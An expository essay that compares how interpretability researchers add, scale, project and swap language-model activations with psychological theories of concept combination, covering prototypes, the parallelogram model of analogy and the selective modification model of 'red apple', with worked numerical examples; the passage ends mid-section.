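# Do operations on AI model activations match the operations people perform on concepts?

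## Concepts in psychology, activations in models, and what would count as a match

Conceptual combination is the process by which people form a new concept from two or more they already have. Someone who knows what apples are and what red looks like can understand "red apple", and can do the same with phrases nobody has said before. Psychologists have been building formal models of this process for more than forty years. More recently, interpretability researchers, who study how trained neural networks produce their outputs, have begun to add, subtract, scale and swap patterns of activity inside language models. They describe the results in terms a psychologist would recognise, such as strengthening a concept, removing it or replacing it with another. It is an open question whether these are the same operations that psychologists study.

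To study the concept "red apple", a psychologist would ask some people to list the properties of apples, ask others to rate various pieces of fruit as examples of a red apple, and look for a rule that predicts the ratings from the lists. An interpretability researcher would run a language model on many sentences about red things and many about things of other colours, record the numbers inside the network, and subtract the second set's average from the first's. The researcher would then add the result to the network's activity while it processes "apple", and check whether the model starts to write about red apples. Both could report that they had combined red with apple. Whether the two reports mean the same thing depends on what each field means by "concept", "feature" and "operation".

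### Concepts, prototypes and typicality

A concept, in psychology, is a mental representation that lets a person treat different things as the same kind of thing and draw conclusions about new ones. On the classical account, a concept is a definition, a list of conditions that every member meets and nothing else does. Eleanor Rosch's experiments in the 1970s made this account hard to defend. She asked 200 American college students to rate, from 1 to 7, how good an example of furniture various items were. Chair and sofa tied for first place, lamp came 31st and telephone 60th. A definition can't produce such a ranking, because an item either meets the conditions or doesn't. People also confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm the same of less typical birds.

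Psychologists call this graded quality typicality, and many of them explain it with a prototype: a summary of the usual properties of a concept's members, each with a weight. In the simplest version, the typicality of an item x is a weighted sum,

typicality(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x),

where fᵢ(x) records how far x has property i, and wᵢ is how much that property counts. Psychologists call the properties features. For apple they might include being round, sweet, red and grown on trees. A Granny Smith loses points on colour and keeps the rest, so it comes out as a slightly worse example of an apple than a red one. No single property has to hold of every member.

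Typicality differs from category membership. The philosophers Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis pointed out in 1999 that people who rank robins above ostriches as examples of birds still insist that being a bird is all-or-nothing. Asking people how good an example something is may therefore produce different data from asking whether it is an example at all, and a model can fit one set of data but not the other.

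Prototypes describe single concepts fairly well. Combining concepts is harder, because the meaning of the whole must follow, by systematic rules, from the meanings of the parts. Philosophers and linguists call this requirement compositionality. It is hard to see how anyone could understand a new phrase without something like it. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (Shani, 2026) writes composition as a function, Comp: Cⁿ × R → C, which takes several concepts and a way of combining them and returns one concept. In Shani's example, horse plus stripes gives zebra. The example also shows how easily the requirement fails, because a horse with painted stripes is a striped horse but not a zebra.

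Even "red apple" is hard to explain. Red hair is a different colour from a red fire engine, so a rule that gives every noun the same red will get some phrases wrong. One well-known proposal, the selective modification model, has "red" change only the colour entry in the description of an apple. Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith raised a sharper objection in 1981 with "pet fish". A guppy is an excellent pet fish but a mediocre pet and a mediocre fish, and neither averaging the two typicality scores nor taking the lower one can produce the high score for "pet fish". Defenders of prototypes reply that people combine properties rather than scores, drop the properties that clash (pets are cuddly, fish aren't), and then add what they know about actual pet fish. This fits the data better, but the meaning of the phrase then depends on knowledge of real guppies and no longer follows from "pet" and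 "fish" alone.

Representing concepts as vectors also leaves open how they combine. Shani rated ten mathematical frameworks on thirteen things that people and machines do with concepts, such as judging similarity, generalising and composing. Geometry, the family that includes vectors, got full marks for similarity but only partial marks for composition. The frameworks that got full marks for composition were logic, algebra and category theory. These ratings are Shani's judgments, not measurements, but they are well reasoned, since nothing in the geometry determines which arithmetic operation should represent applying "red" to "apple". This gap affects both sides of the comparison, because language models store what they compute as vectors and some cognitive scientists argue that human concepts are vectors too.

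### Activations, directions and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and each token position it computes a vector, an ordered list of numbers, usually thousands of entries long. This vector is the activation, written h below. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it on:

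h(after the layer) = h(before the layer) + update.

Researchers call the running total the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it as a shared memory that every layer uses. Before the first layer, it holds little more than the identity of the current token. After the last layer, multiplying it by one fixed matrix gives a score for every token that could come next. In "red apple", the activation at "apple" therefore starts with no information about "red". Some layer has to add that information from the position of "red", and that step is the natural place to look for the model's version of combination.

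Part of each update comes from neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron adds a fixed vector multiplied by the neuron's current strength. They compare the neuron to a steering vector, which researchers add to push a model's output towards a concept, except that here the context sets its strength. Since the model constantly adds vectors itself, it is less surprising, and a bit less informative, that adding vectors from outside has sensible effects.

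Many methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, a line along which the concept varies. If u is a vector of length 1 pointing that way, the dot product h·u (multiply the matching entries, then add up) measures how strongly the concept is present. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 130 papers and finds this assumption behind many of the methods, but it also lists proposed alternatives, including circles, fuzzy clusters and curved surfaces.

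Looking for directions one at a time is slow, and a model seems to represent more concepts than its vectors have entries. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of vectors while using only a few of them at a time:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, with nearly all the f's at zero.

Each dictionary entry is a "feature" in the machine-learning sense, a direction that ideally responds to a single property. Researchers don't specify these properties in advance. They label each entry afterwards, often with the help of another language model, by looking at the texts on which it is most active. These labels can be misleading. Wehner and colleagues cite evidence that the contexts in which a feature is active don't always predict how it affects the output.

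Researchers still disagree about whether the right unit is a neuron, a direction or a region of activation space. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) revived the case for neurons by reporting that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reported that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

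### Ways to change an activation

An intervention changes an activation h while the model runs. Wehner and colleagues divide it into two parts. The concept operator o represents the concept and can be a vector, a matrix, or one of each. The steering function is the formula that applies the operator to the activation, F(h, o) → h′. The two can be chosen independently. The same vector for red can be used in a formula that strengthens red or in one that removes it, so a report that "the red vector works" is incomplete unless it also gives the formula.

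A popular operator is a difference of means. The researcher collects activations for texts that have the concept and texts that lack it, and subtracts the averages:

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻).

To get a vector for honesty, for instance, the researcher can use prompts that tell the model to be honest and prompts that tell it to lie. v captures every difference between the two sets, including unintended ones. If the sentences about red things are also mostly about fruit, v is partly a fruit vector. Wehner and colleagues therefore prefer matched pairs, which differ in the concept and as little else as possible.

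The table lists the main steering functions, where u is a unit vector for red. The last column applies each function to a made-up activation with two entries, redness 2 and roundness 5, so u = (1, 0).

| Intervention | Formula | Result for h = (2, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Add a vector | h + αv | (5, 5), with v = u and α = 3 |
| Scale a feature | h + (β − 1)(h·u)u | (4, 5), with β = 2 |
| Set a feature to a value | h + (c − h·u)u | (6, 5), with c = 6 |
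| Project a feature out | h − (h·u)u | (0, 5) |
| Multiply by a matrix and add a vector | Mh + b | (5, 2.5), if M doubles redness and halves roundness, and b = (1, 0) |
| Swap in a value from another input | h + (h₂·u − h·u)u | (7, 5), with h₂ = (7, 1) |

The choice of formula matters because adding to a feature, setting it and scaling it can give different results. If something is already very red, at (6, 5), addition moves it to (9, 5), whereas setting the feature leaves it at (6, 5). If something has no red in it, at (0, 5), doubling its redness has no effect. Making a thing redder is a different operation from making it red, and a psychological theory of "red apple" also has to specify which one people perform.

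Adding, scaling, setting and projecting out are all special cases of Mh + b. Addition uses M = I (the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged) and b = αv. Projecting out uses M = I − uuᵀ and b = 0. The general form can also rotate activations, or rescale them along many directions at once using conceptors, which are matrices that summarise the region a set of activations fills. Some researchers choose M and b to give one group of activations the average and spread of another.

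Swapping, which Wehner and colleagues leave out of their survey, needs no stored operator because the new value comes from a second input. Researchers usually call it activation patching or an interchange intervention. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrites the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts.

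A swap can also be partial. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, write the general form as

ĥ = A⁻¹((I − D)A(h_target) + D A(h_source)),

where A re-expresses an activation in new coordinates, D picks out the coordinates that encode one variable, such as colour, and A⁻¹ changes back. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses a variant that needs only one input. It exchanges the activation's coordinates on two concept vectors and leaves the part at right angles to both alone.

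Even so, an operator may not capture its concept. A vector can be good at detecting a concept in text and still be poor at adding it to a model's output. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of vector for both abilities on two fairly small Gemma models, with 500 concepts for each layer tested. The detection test measured how well a vector picked out text containing the concept. In the steering test, a language model graded the altered output for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. Difference-of-means vectors were among the best detectors, but asking for the concept in the prompt steered the model better than any intervention. Sparse-autoencoder features did worse than difference-of-means vectors on both tests.

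### Three things called operations, and three kinds of match

The word "operation" covers three things here: what an experimenter does to a model's activations from outside, what the model itself does between layers every time it runs, and what psychologists think happens in the mind of a person who hears "red apple". Arguments that switch between these meanings tend to sound stronger than they are. If adding the red vector makes the model write about red apples, the experimenter's intervention has succeeded. Separate evidence is needed to show that the model itself combines concepts by adding vectors, or that people do.

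There is a formal match when the psychologist's model and the activation operation use the same formula, or formulas that convert into each other. For example, the weighted sum for typicality is a dot product between weights and properties, and Wu and colleagues detect a concept with a dot product between v and h. But the psychologist's entries are properties that people can name, such as sweet or round, while a single entry in the residual stream usually has no agreed meaning. Formal matches are also easy to find because linear algebra is used so widely. Updating a savings balance for interest and a monthly deposit involves multiplying and then adding, as in Mh + b, but this is no evidence that the account has concepts. A formal match is therefore more interesting when the formula is unusual.

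A behavioural match requires the operation to produce the same pattern of judgments as people, including their errors. A researcher might apply the operation for red to the activations for forty kinds of fruit, obtain a typicality score for each, and correlate the scores with people's ratings. Errors are the most informative part of the comparison because almost any sensible method will rank a Red Delicious above a lime as a red apple, while far fewer will reproduce a case where people contradict themselves.

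Methods can also agree because they share the same input. Shani compared nine ways of sorting concepts into categories with the way people sort them, and the methods disagreed most about "crowbar". In the human data it is a carpenter's tool, but all four methods that used word vectors as input wrongly put it among the birds, because "crowbar" starts with "crow". The cosine similarity of "crowbar" and "crow", a measure that reaches 1 when vectors point the same way, was 0.735, compared with at most 0.32 for "crowbar" and any other tool. Similarly, a language model may agree with people because it learned from text that people wrote.

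The mechanistic match is the hardest to establish because the model must carry out the operation itself when it processes the phrase, without an experimenter's intervention. One test is causal abstraction, which *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes as checking whether variables inside a network behave under intervention like the variables of a simpler causal model. For "red apple", the simpler model might have one variable for colour and one for kind of fruit. The researcher pairs each variable with some part of the activations, swaps those parts between inputs, and checks whether the output changes as the simpler model predicts.

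A swap that produces the expected output can still mislead researchers, because it can push activations outside their natural distribution. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a class whose activations fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its top point gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. In tests on real networks, they found that three common methods (mean-difference vectors, sparse autoencoders and learned swaps) all moved activations away from their natural distribution. Sometimes this is harmless, because the extra component doesn't affect later layers. In other cases, it can activate a pathway that the model doesn't use on ordinary inputs, and that pathway may produce the output the researcher hoped for. Grant and colleagues demonstrated the harmful case only in synthetic settings,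 so it is unclear how often it happens in large models.

Deleting a component can give a different result from swapping it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves this for an idealised model in which several components support the same decision. Deleting any one of them moves the decision only halfway to flipping, but swapping any one of them flips it. A researcher who only used deletion would conclude that none of the components matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends checking that the swap restores the behaviour, that deletion destroys it, that a simpler circuit put in the component's place preserves it, and that the effect carries over to examples not used to find it. When components are redundant, researchers may have to delete several at once to destroy the behaviour.

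For "red apple", good evidence might start with the finding that, when the model processes ordinary text with nothing altered, the sum of the updates at "apple" includes the red vector. Subtracting that component should then leave the model unable to give the colour, and replacing it with the corresponding component from "green apple" should make the model answer "green". The same should hold for red cars and red doors, which the researcher did not use to find the vector. If the same vector also appears for red hair, some later step has to turn it into the colour ginger.

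## King and queen: relations as differences between vectors

The red vector in the last example came from subtracting one average activation from another. Psychologists proposed the same kind of subtraction in 1973 to explain how people solve analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" Since the two fields share a formula, the main question is whether people and language models behave as it predicts.

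### The parallelogram model

Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973), in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, treated each concept as a point in a space with a few dimensions, and the relation between two concepts as the arrow from one point to the other. To solve "A is to B as C is to what?", a person takes the arrow from A to B and starts it at C instead. It ends at the ideal answer,

x = C + (B − A).

The points A, B, x and C are the corners of a parallelogram, which gives the model its name. A word rarely lies exactly at x, so the model also includes the rule that the closer an option lies to x, the more likely people are to pick it.

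Suppose each concept has two coordinates, royalty and femaleness, with man at (1, 1), woman at (1, 4), king at (6, 1) and queen at (7, 5). The arrow from man to woman is (0, 3), and adding it to king gives (6, 4). The closest concept to that point is queen, about 1.4 units away, while king is 3 units away and woman is 5, so the model outputs queen. The match is approximate because the arrow from king to queen is (1, 4), a little longer than the arrow from man to woman.

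Rumelhart and Abrahamson took their coordinates from a map of 30 mammals that the psychologist Nancy Henley had built from people's ratings of how different the animals are. Its three dimensions roughly correspond to size, ferocity and humanness. Thirty-five students ranked four possible answers to problems such as "rat is to pig as goat is to what?", for which the favourite was cow. Students ranked the option nearest the ideal point first 70.9% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. In a second experiment, different problems with the same ideal point mostly produced the same pattern of answers, although a few clearly didn't.

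The third experiment comes closest to conceptual combination, because the students formed new concepts at locations that only the arithmetic specified. They learned about three invented animals, the bof, the dax and the zuk, only by solving analogies that contained them. Rumelhart and Abrahamson had placed the bof between the elephant and the camel, and several students later described it as camel-sized. When the students rated how different each invented animal was from the 30 real ones, their ratings had correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 with distances on the map.

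However, animals suit this model unusually well. They differ by degrees along a few dimensions, and the map was built from similarity ratings. Unlike "nurse is to patient", "rat is to pig" involves no particular relation beyond such differences. The students also chose from four options that the experimenters had deliberately spaced out.

### Word vectors and steering vectors

Testing the model on a whole vocabulary requires coordinates for every word, which two methods from the 2010s provide. Word2vec trains a small network to predict words from their neighbours in text, and GloVe fits vectors to counts of how often words appear near each other. Each gives a word one fixed vector, typically with 300 entries. Neither method trains on analogies, yet king + woman − man often gives a vector near queen's. This calculation uses the 1973 formula, but with coordinates from text instead of people's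 ratings.

Difference-of-means steering vectors use it too. When the texts come in n matched pairs, one about a woman and one about a man, the difference between the two averages is also the average of the differences within the pairs:

v = (1/n) × the sum of all the differences (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ).

Each difference is a B − A, so v is the average arrow over n pairs. Adding v to a new activation h gives h + v, which is the parallelogram formula with h as C. In the example above, man to woman is (0, 3) and king to queen is (1, 4), so v is (0.5, 3.5). Averaging halves the extra royalty found only in the second pair. With hundreds of pairs, such quirks nearly cancel out, but any quirk that all the pairs share remains in v.

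Steering differs from the psychological model in two ways. First, the researcher can multiply v by any strength α, whereas the parallelogram fixes α at 1. Second, the remaining layers compute from the altered activation instead of looking up the word nearest to it, and this computation may be much more complicated than moving to a neighbouring point.

Early reports of word-vector analogies also made the method look better than it was. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, recount two criticisms. Linzen showed in 2016 that the computed point is often closest to one of the three input words, and that the expected answer comes first only because the test excludes those words. In the example, if woman were at (1, 2) and queen at (7, 3), the computed point would be (6, 2). Queen would still be 1.4 units away, but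 king would be only 1 unit away, so without the exclusion, the answer to "man is to woman as king is to what?" would be "king". In 2017, Rogers and colleagues added that the similarities among the input words often predict the expected answer, whatever the relation. Queen is close to king anyway, so a method that ignored man and woman could still get the right answer.

### How well the parallelogram predicts people

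Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020), in *Parallelograms revisited*, tested that possibility on human answers. They had 486 people complete more than 800 analogies in their own words, and ranked the whole vocabulary by the parallelogram rule and by a cruder one, similarity to C alone. The two rules did about equally well on people's most common answers, but the cruder rule did better over all the answers. With GloVe vectors, it gave the better rank to 57% of the answers on which the two rules differed. When Liu and colleagues reran the analysis, the parallelogram rule's top-ranked word matched a human answer only 4.8% of the time.

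People in a hurry may write a word that resembles C, so free answers might understate how well the formula describes the way people understand relations. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, had already run a more direct test. They showed people two word pairs, such as "kitten : cat" and "chick : chicken", and asked them to rate how similar the two relations were from 1 to 7. After exclusions, 665 people rated 6,200 comparisons covering ten types of relation. The model's prediction was the cosine similarity between the difference vectors B − A and D − C.

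The results depended heavily on the type of relation. Cosine similarity predicted ratings best for relations such as that between a person and their tool ("soldier : gun"). It failed completely for synonyms ("car : auto"), contrasts ("old : young") and attributes that a thing lacks ("fire : cold"). A measure that also used the arrows' lengths predicted ratings better for contrasts and missing attributes, but still poorly.

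The geometry explains some of these failures. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, point out that no single vector can represent "opposite". If adding v to "possible" gives "impossible", then adding v to "impossible" must give "possible". Adding v twice therefore returns to the starting point, so v must be zero. For synonym pairs such as "car : auto" and "rapid : quick", the difference vectors are both short, but there is no reason for two short vectors to point the same way.

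A more general difficulty is that people's judgments of how similar two relations are can depend on which pair they see first. For each of 500 comparisons, Chen and colleagues showed the pairs in one order to some people and in the reverse order to others, collecting about 50 ratings per order. When "angry : smile" came before "exhausted : run", the average similarity rating was 4.76. In the reverse order it was 2.36. This is probably because the first pair determines which relation people look for in the second. Anger puts people off smiling and exhaustion puts them off running, so the relations seem similar in the first order. But someone who starts with "exhausted : run" may think of running as the cause of exhaustion, which doesn't fit the second pair because smiling doesn't make people angry.

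The order made a statistically significant difference in 77 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about 25. (The 2020 paper, which reports the same experiment, gives 75.) Most comparisons showed no clear asymmetry, but the formula can't produce any. Each pair has one fixed arrow, and the cosine between two arrows is the same in either order. For (0, 3) and (1, 4), it is 0.97 both ways. This is true of any fixed vectors, so better word vectors wouldn't help.

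Chains of analogies cause a similar problem. People accept that nurse is to patient as mother is to baby, and that mother is to baby as frog is to tadpole, but not that nurse is to patient as frog is to tadpole. Across twelve such triples, people rated the three analogies 5.44, 5.43 and 2.99 out of 7 on average. If relations were points in a space, two that both lie close to a third couldn't lie far from each other. Peterson and colleagues tested this by rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and assuming that similarity falls off exponentially with distance. The lowest similarity must then be at least the product of the other two. For the averages above, the product is 0.55 and the lowest similarity is 0.33. Nine of the twelve triples broke the rule by a statistically reliable margin. The researchers had picked triples they expected to break it, so the experiment doesn't show how common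 such cases are.

"Mother : baby" causes the trouble because it contains two relations, caring for someone and being someone's parent, and people switch between them. Peterson and colleagues accept that a parallelogram model might still work if the vectors changed with context. In *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues (2024) defend vectors as a general account of human concepts. They concede that the parallelogram method has flaws, but argue that vector spaces can support analogy by other means. That seems logically right to me, but it means giving up the simple formula.

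The parallelogram does better at predicting which analogies people like. Liu and colleagues gave the same problems to six language models and had people rate the analogies completed by both humans and models. Completions that came closer to forming a parallelogram in GloVe's space got higher ratings, but those more similar to C did not. People may therefore recognise a good parallelogram more easily than they produce one. However, the correlation between fit and rating was only 0.19, so fit explains about 4% of the variation in ratings.

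### Relation vectors inside language models

Liu and colleagues also looked for parallelograms in the activations of four of the models, but these predicted the ratings much worse than GloVe did. A model can evidently complete analogies well without its raw activations forming neat parallelograms. But there is evidence that some models add a vector for a relation when they recall a fact.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, asked GPT2-Medium, a small model, for the capital of Poland. After each layer, they applied the model's final decoding matrix to the activation to see which word scored highest. By layer 18 the top word was "Poland". At layer 19, the feed-forward network (the part of a layer that contains the neurons) added its update, and the top word became "Warsaw".

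To test whether the update was just a vector for Warsaw, the researchers inserted it while the model processed a meaningless, repetitive string of words that had led it to predict "China" and contained nothing to suggest a capital. The model's top prediction changed to "Beijing". Across all the countries, the transplanted update made the right capital the top answer 21.3% of the time and raised its average rank from about 10th to about 3rd. A vector for capitalising a word succeeded 53.5% of the time, and one for the past tense 7.8%.

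So the model itself seems to compute something like C + v, where C is the country and v is "capital of". But the transplant had no real effect in about 37% of the country cases, and the researchers had to replace the updates of six layers to get good results. They found the mechanism only for one-to-one relations, and only when the model had to recall the answer from training. When the answer was already in the prompt, the model barely needed these feed-forward updates.

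Feucht and colleagues offer a reason why the arithmetic often looks poor on raw activations. The activation for "Athens" holds its meaning, but also its spelling, its capital letter and much else that has nothing to do with Greece. They therefore used attention heads, the components that move information between token positions, as filters. Earlier work had found some heads in Llama-2-7b that copy the meanings of words and others that copy their exact spelling. The researchers added up the matrices that determine what the 80 strongest meaning-copying heads write, and multiplied each activation by the total, L. They then computed

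L·Athens − L·Greece + L·China

and checked whether the nearest word was Beijing. Accuracy rose from 47% on raw activations to 80%. For changes of spelling, such as code to coding, the heads that copy exact tokens worked better. Keeping only 256 of the 4,096 dimensions did no harm, so the useful information occupies a fairly small subspace.

This test was easier than finding a word in a full vocabulary, since the candidates were only the words in that task. But it allowed input words as answers, which the older tests excluded, and many of its errors were input words. The result also makes the weak parallelograms that Liu and colleagues found in models less surprising, because they measured raw activations. Filtering the activations might have revealed a closer fit to human ratings.

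On the project's web page, Feucht and colleagues speculate that the "capital of" update in GPT2-Medium is the same vector as Athens − Greece in the meaning subspace. If so, GPT2-Medium would be adding the vector that the psychological model describes. But the two experiments used different language models, and the link remains a guess.

### Function vectors and concept vectors

A prompt can also show a model a relation through examples. Given "hot : cold, big : small, clean :", a language model will usually continue with "dirty". In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the attention heads that carry the relation from the examples to the answer. They first recorded each head's average output on prompts like this one. Then they shuffled the answers, so that the examples no longer showed any relation, and replaced one head's output at a time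 with its recorded average. If this raised the probability of the right answer, the head helped carry the relation. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads that had the largest effect.

Adding this vector to the activation for a word given without examples raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the largest Llama 2 model. These figures cover only words that the model got right when given examples.

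One of the six tasks was finding opposites, which can't be done by adding a fixed displacement to each word. A function vector must therefore work differently from B − A. Todd and colleagues found that adding it in late layers had little effect, which suggests that it triggers computation in the layers that follow. It is closer to an instruction to find the opposite than to a displacement from a word to its opposite. Both operations have the form h + v, so we can't tell them apart from the formula alone.

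Human concepts of relations should also stay the same when the format changes. Someone who understands "opposite" can apply it in French or in a multiple-choice test. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested whether function vectors are also stable across formats. They used seven relations, including opposites, synonyms and cause and effect, in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice. They tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

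The researchers ranked the attention heads in two ways. First, they used the restoration test above to measure how much each head affects the answer. Second, they compared each head's outputs on all 1,050 prompts to see whether prompts with the same relation produced similar outputs regardless of format. They call the sum of the outputs of the top heads in this second ranking a concept vector.

The two rankings shared no heads in the top five in any of the four models, and at most four in the top 20. Measured by cosine similarity, the function vectors depended more on format than on relation. Vectors for the same relation in different formats were nearly at right angles, while in the larger Llama model, vectors from the same type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even across different relations.

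The researchers tested the effect of steering on the larger Llama model with a prompt that mixed examples of opposites with examples of French translation and ended in "salty". Without steering, the model favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. A function vector for opposites taken from English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. With one taken from French questions, the model instead favoured the beginnings of French opposites, and with one taken from multiple-choice questions, it mostly produced an opening bracket. Concept vectors taken from the English, French and multiple-choice questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points respectively.

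Concept vectors look more like the psychologist's idea of a relation, but they had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. They can therefore strengthen a relation that is already present but can't introduce one. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the model may use concept vectors to detect a relation and function vectors to carry it out, or that the concept vectors may belong to a backup circuit, but their experiments don't settle which.

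*Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025) analyses an idealised transformer in which adding one task vector to any suitable word vector gives the answer. Opiełka and colleagues call this account incomplete because, in real models, the vector that produces the answer depends on the format as well as the task.

### Replacing a concept and a relation together

If a model stores "China" and "capital of" separately, it should be possible to change either one, or both. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, tried this in Gemma 2 2B. They used sparse autoencoders to find groups of features that became active together across neighbouring layers, and matched the groups to particular concepts and relations. To replace China with Nigeria, they set the China features to zero and turned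 up the Nigeria features. Changing both parts at once is roughly

h − (China + capital) + (Nigeria + currency).

Asked for the capital of China, the altered model answered "Naira", Nigeria's currency. The table gives the average success rates for all three tasks.

| Task | Replace the concept | Replace the relation | Replace both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
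| Changing verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For countries, the two replacements hardly seem to interfere with each other. If they succeeded independently, both would work about 89% of the time (0.96 × 0.93), which is close to the observed 90%. For translation, the same calculation gives 74%, so the observed 64% suggests some interference.

The 19% for verbs averages very different results. Replacing both parts worked 79% of the time when the new relation was "first letter of", but 2% or less for synonyms, opposites and past tenses. Some failures mixed the old request with the new one. For example, when the researchers started from a request for the opposite of "break" and tried to steer the model to a capitalised "include", it produced "Exclude", which has the new verb and capital letter but keeps the old relation, "opposite". The verb groups were also less specific, since removing them lowered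 accuracy on the country questions to 73%. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads may carry relations such as "opposite", which would fit the success of function vectors on that task.

### Formula, judgments and mechanism

The parallelogram model has exactly the same form as word-vector analogies. Difference-of-means steering also has this form, except that it involves averaging and a choice of strength. The match doesn't extend to function vectors. Researchers add them in the same way, but the parallelogram model has no counterpart to a vector that makes later layers look up a word's opposite.

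Differences between word vectors only partly match human behaviour. They predict people's ratings for some relations but not others, and they can't reproduce the order effects. The steering experiments add little evidence about this match, because they measured whether answers were correct and didn't compare them with human judgments.

The best evidence for a mechanistic match is the "capital of" update, which the model adds without any intervention. This supports the addition in C + (B − A), at least for one-to-one facts in a small model, but it doesn't show that the model obtained the relation by subtracting A from B. When the relation comes from examples, attention heads pass it on, but none of these experiments shows that they compute a difference.

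The order effects would be a good test of whether language models compare relations as people do. A model's activation for "exhausted : run" can depend on whether "angry : smile" came before it, so a model could in principle show the asymmetry that fixed word vectors rule out. Researchers could extract a relation vector after the first pair, apply it to the second, and check whether reversing the order changes the result for the same comparisons where it changed people's judgments.

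## Red apple: changing one feature of a concept

A researcher who edits activations can make an apple redder by adding to its redness, or make it red by setting its redness to a fixed value. In the selective modification model, the best-known psychological theory of phrases like "red apple", people set the value and also give colour more weight than it has for "apple" alone. *Combining Prototypes* (Smith, Osherson and colleagues, 1988) named the model and made it precise enough to predict typicality ratings.

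### The selective modification model

The model splits a property into an attribute, such as colour, and a value, such as red. A prototype gives each value a number of votes, with more votes for values that are common among the concept's members and easy to notice. It also gives each attribute a weight, called its diagnosticity, which is high if the attribute helps to tell members from non-members. A particular object has votes but no weights. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers:

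| Attribute (weight) | Prototype of "apple" | A particular red apple | A particular brown apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour (1) | red 25, green 5 | red 30 | brown 30 |
| Shape (0.5) | round 15, cylindrical 5 | round 20 | round 20 |
| Texture (0.25) | smooth 25, rough 5 | smooth 30 | smooth 30 |

An object's typicality depends on its similarity to the prototype, which the model calculates with the psychologist Amos Tversky's contrast rule. Votes that the prototype and the object share raise the similarity, and votes that only one of them has lower it:

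similarity = a × (shared votes) − b × (votes only in the prototype) − c × (votes only in the object).

The model applies this rule to each attribute, multiplies each result by the attribute's weight, and adds the weighted results. Suppose a, b and c are all 1. The red apple shares 25 red votes with the prototype. The prototype has 5 green votes that the apple lacks, and the apple has 5 extra red votes, so colour contributes 25 − 5 − 5 = 15. Shape contributes 0.5 × (15 − 5 − 5) = 2.5 and texture 0.25 × (25 − 5 − 5) = 3.75, for a total of 21.25. The brown apple shares no colour votes with the prototype, so colour contributes 0 − 30 − 30 = −60, and the total is −53.75.

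An adjective then changes the prototype. "Red" selects the colour attribute, moves all 30 of its votes to red, and raises its weight. (The example doubles the weight, which is an arbitrary choice.) The weight goes up because people contrast a red apple with green apples rather than with oranges, and only colour separates red apples from green ones. Shape and texture stay as they were. The scores become:

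| Object | As an "apple" | As a "red apple" | As a "brown apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red apple | 21.25 | 66.25 | −113.75 |
| Brown apple | −53.75 | −113.75 | 66.25 |

Each apple fits its own phrase better than it fits "apple", by 45 points for the red apple and 120 for the brown one. Setting the colour by moving the votes, without changing the weight, would give both apples a score of 36.25, a gain of 15 for the red apple and 90 for the brown one. Doubling the weight then adds 30 points to each, so the whole difference between the two gains comes from setting the colour.

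People's ratings have the same pattern. In an experiment published in 1984, Smith and Osherson found that people rate a brown apple as more typical of "brown apple" than of "apple", and that the increase from "apple" to "red apple" is smaller for a red apple. A rule that sets an object's score for the combined concept to the lower of its scores for the adjective and the noun can't produce either increase, because the combined score can never be higher than the score for the noun.

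### How well the model predicts ratings

Smith and colleagues then replaced the invented numbers with data. Thirty students listed properties of 15 fruits and another 30 listed properties of 15 vegetables, with 90 seconds for each item. A value's votes were the number of times students mentioned it, and an attribute's weight depended on how well it separated the fruits from the vegetables. A third group of 30 students rated, from 0 to 10, how good an example each item was of "fruit" or "vegetable" and of phrases made with "red", "white", "round" and "long".

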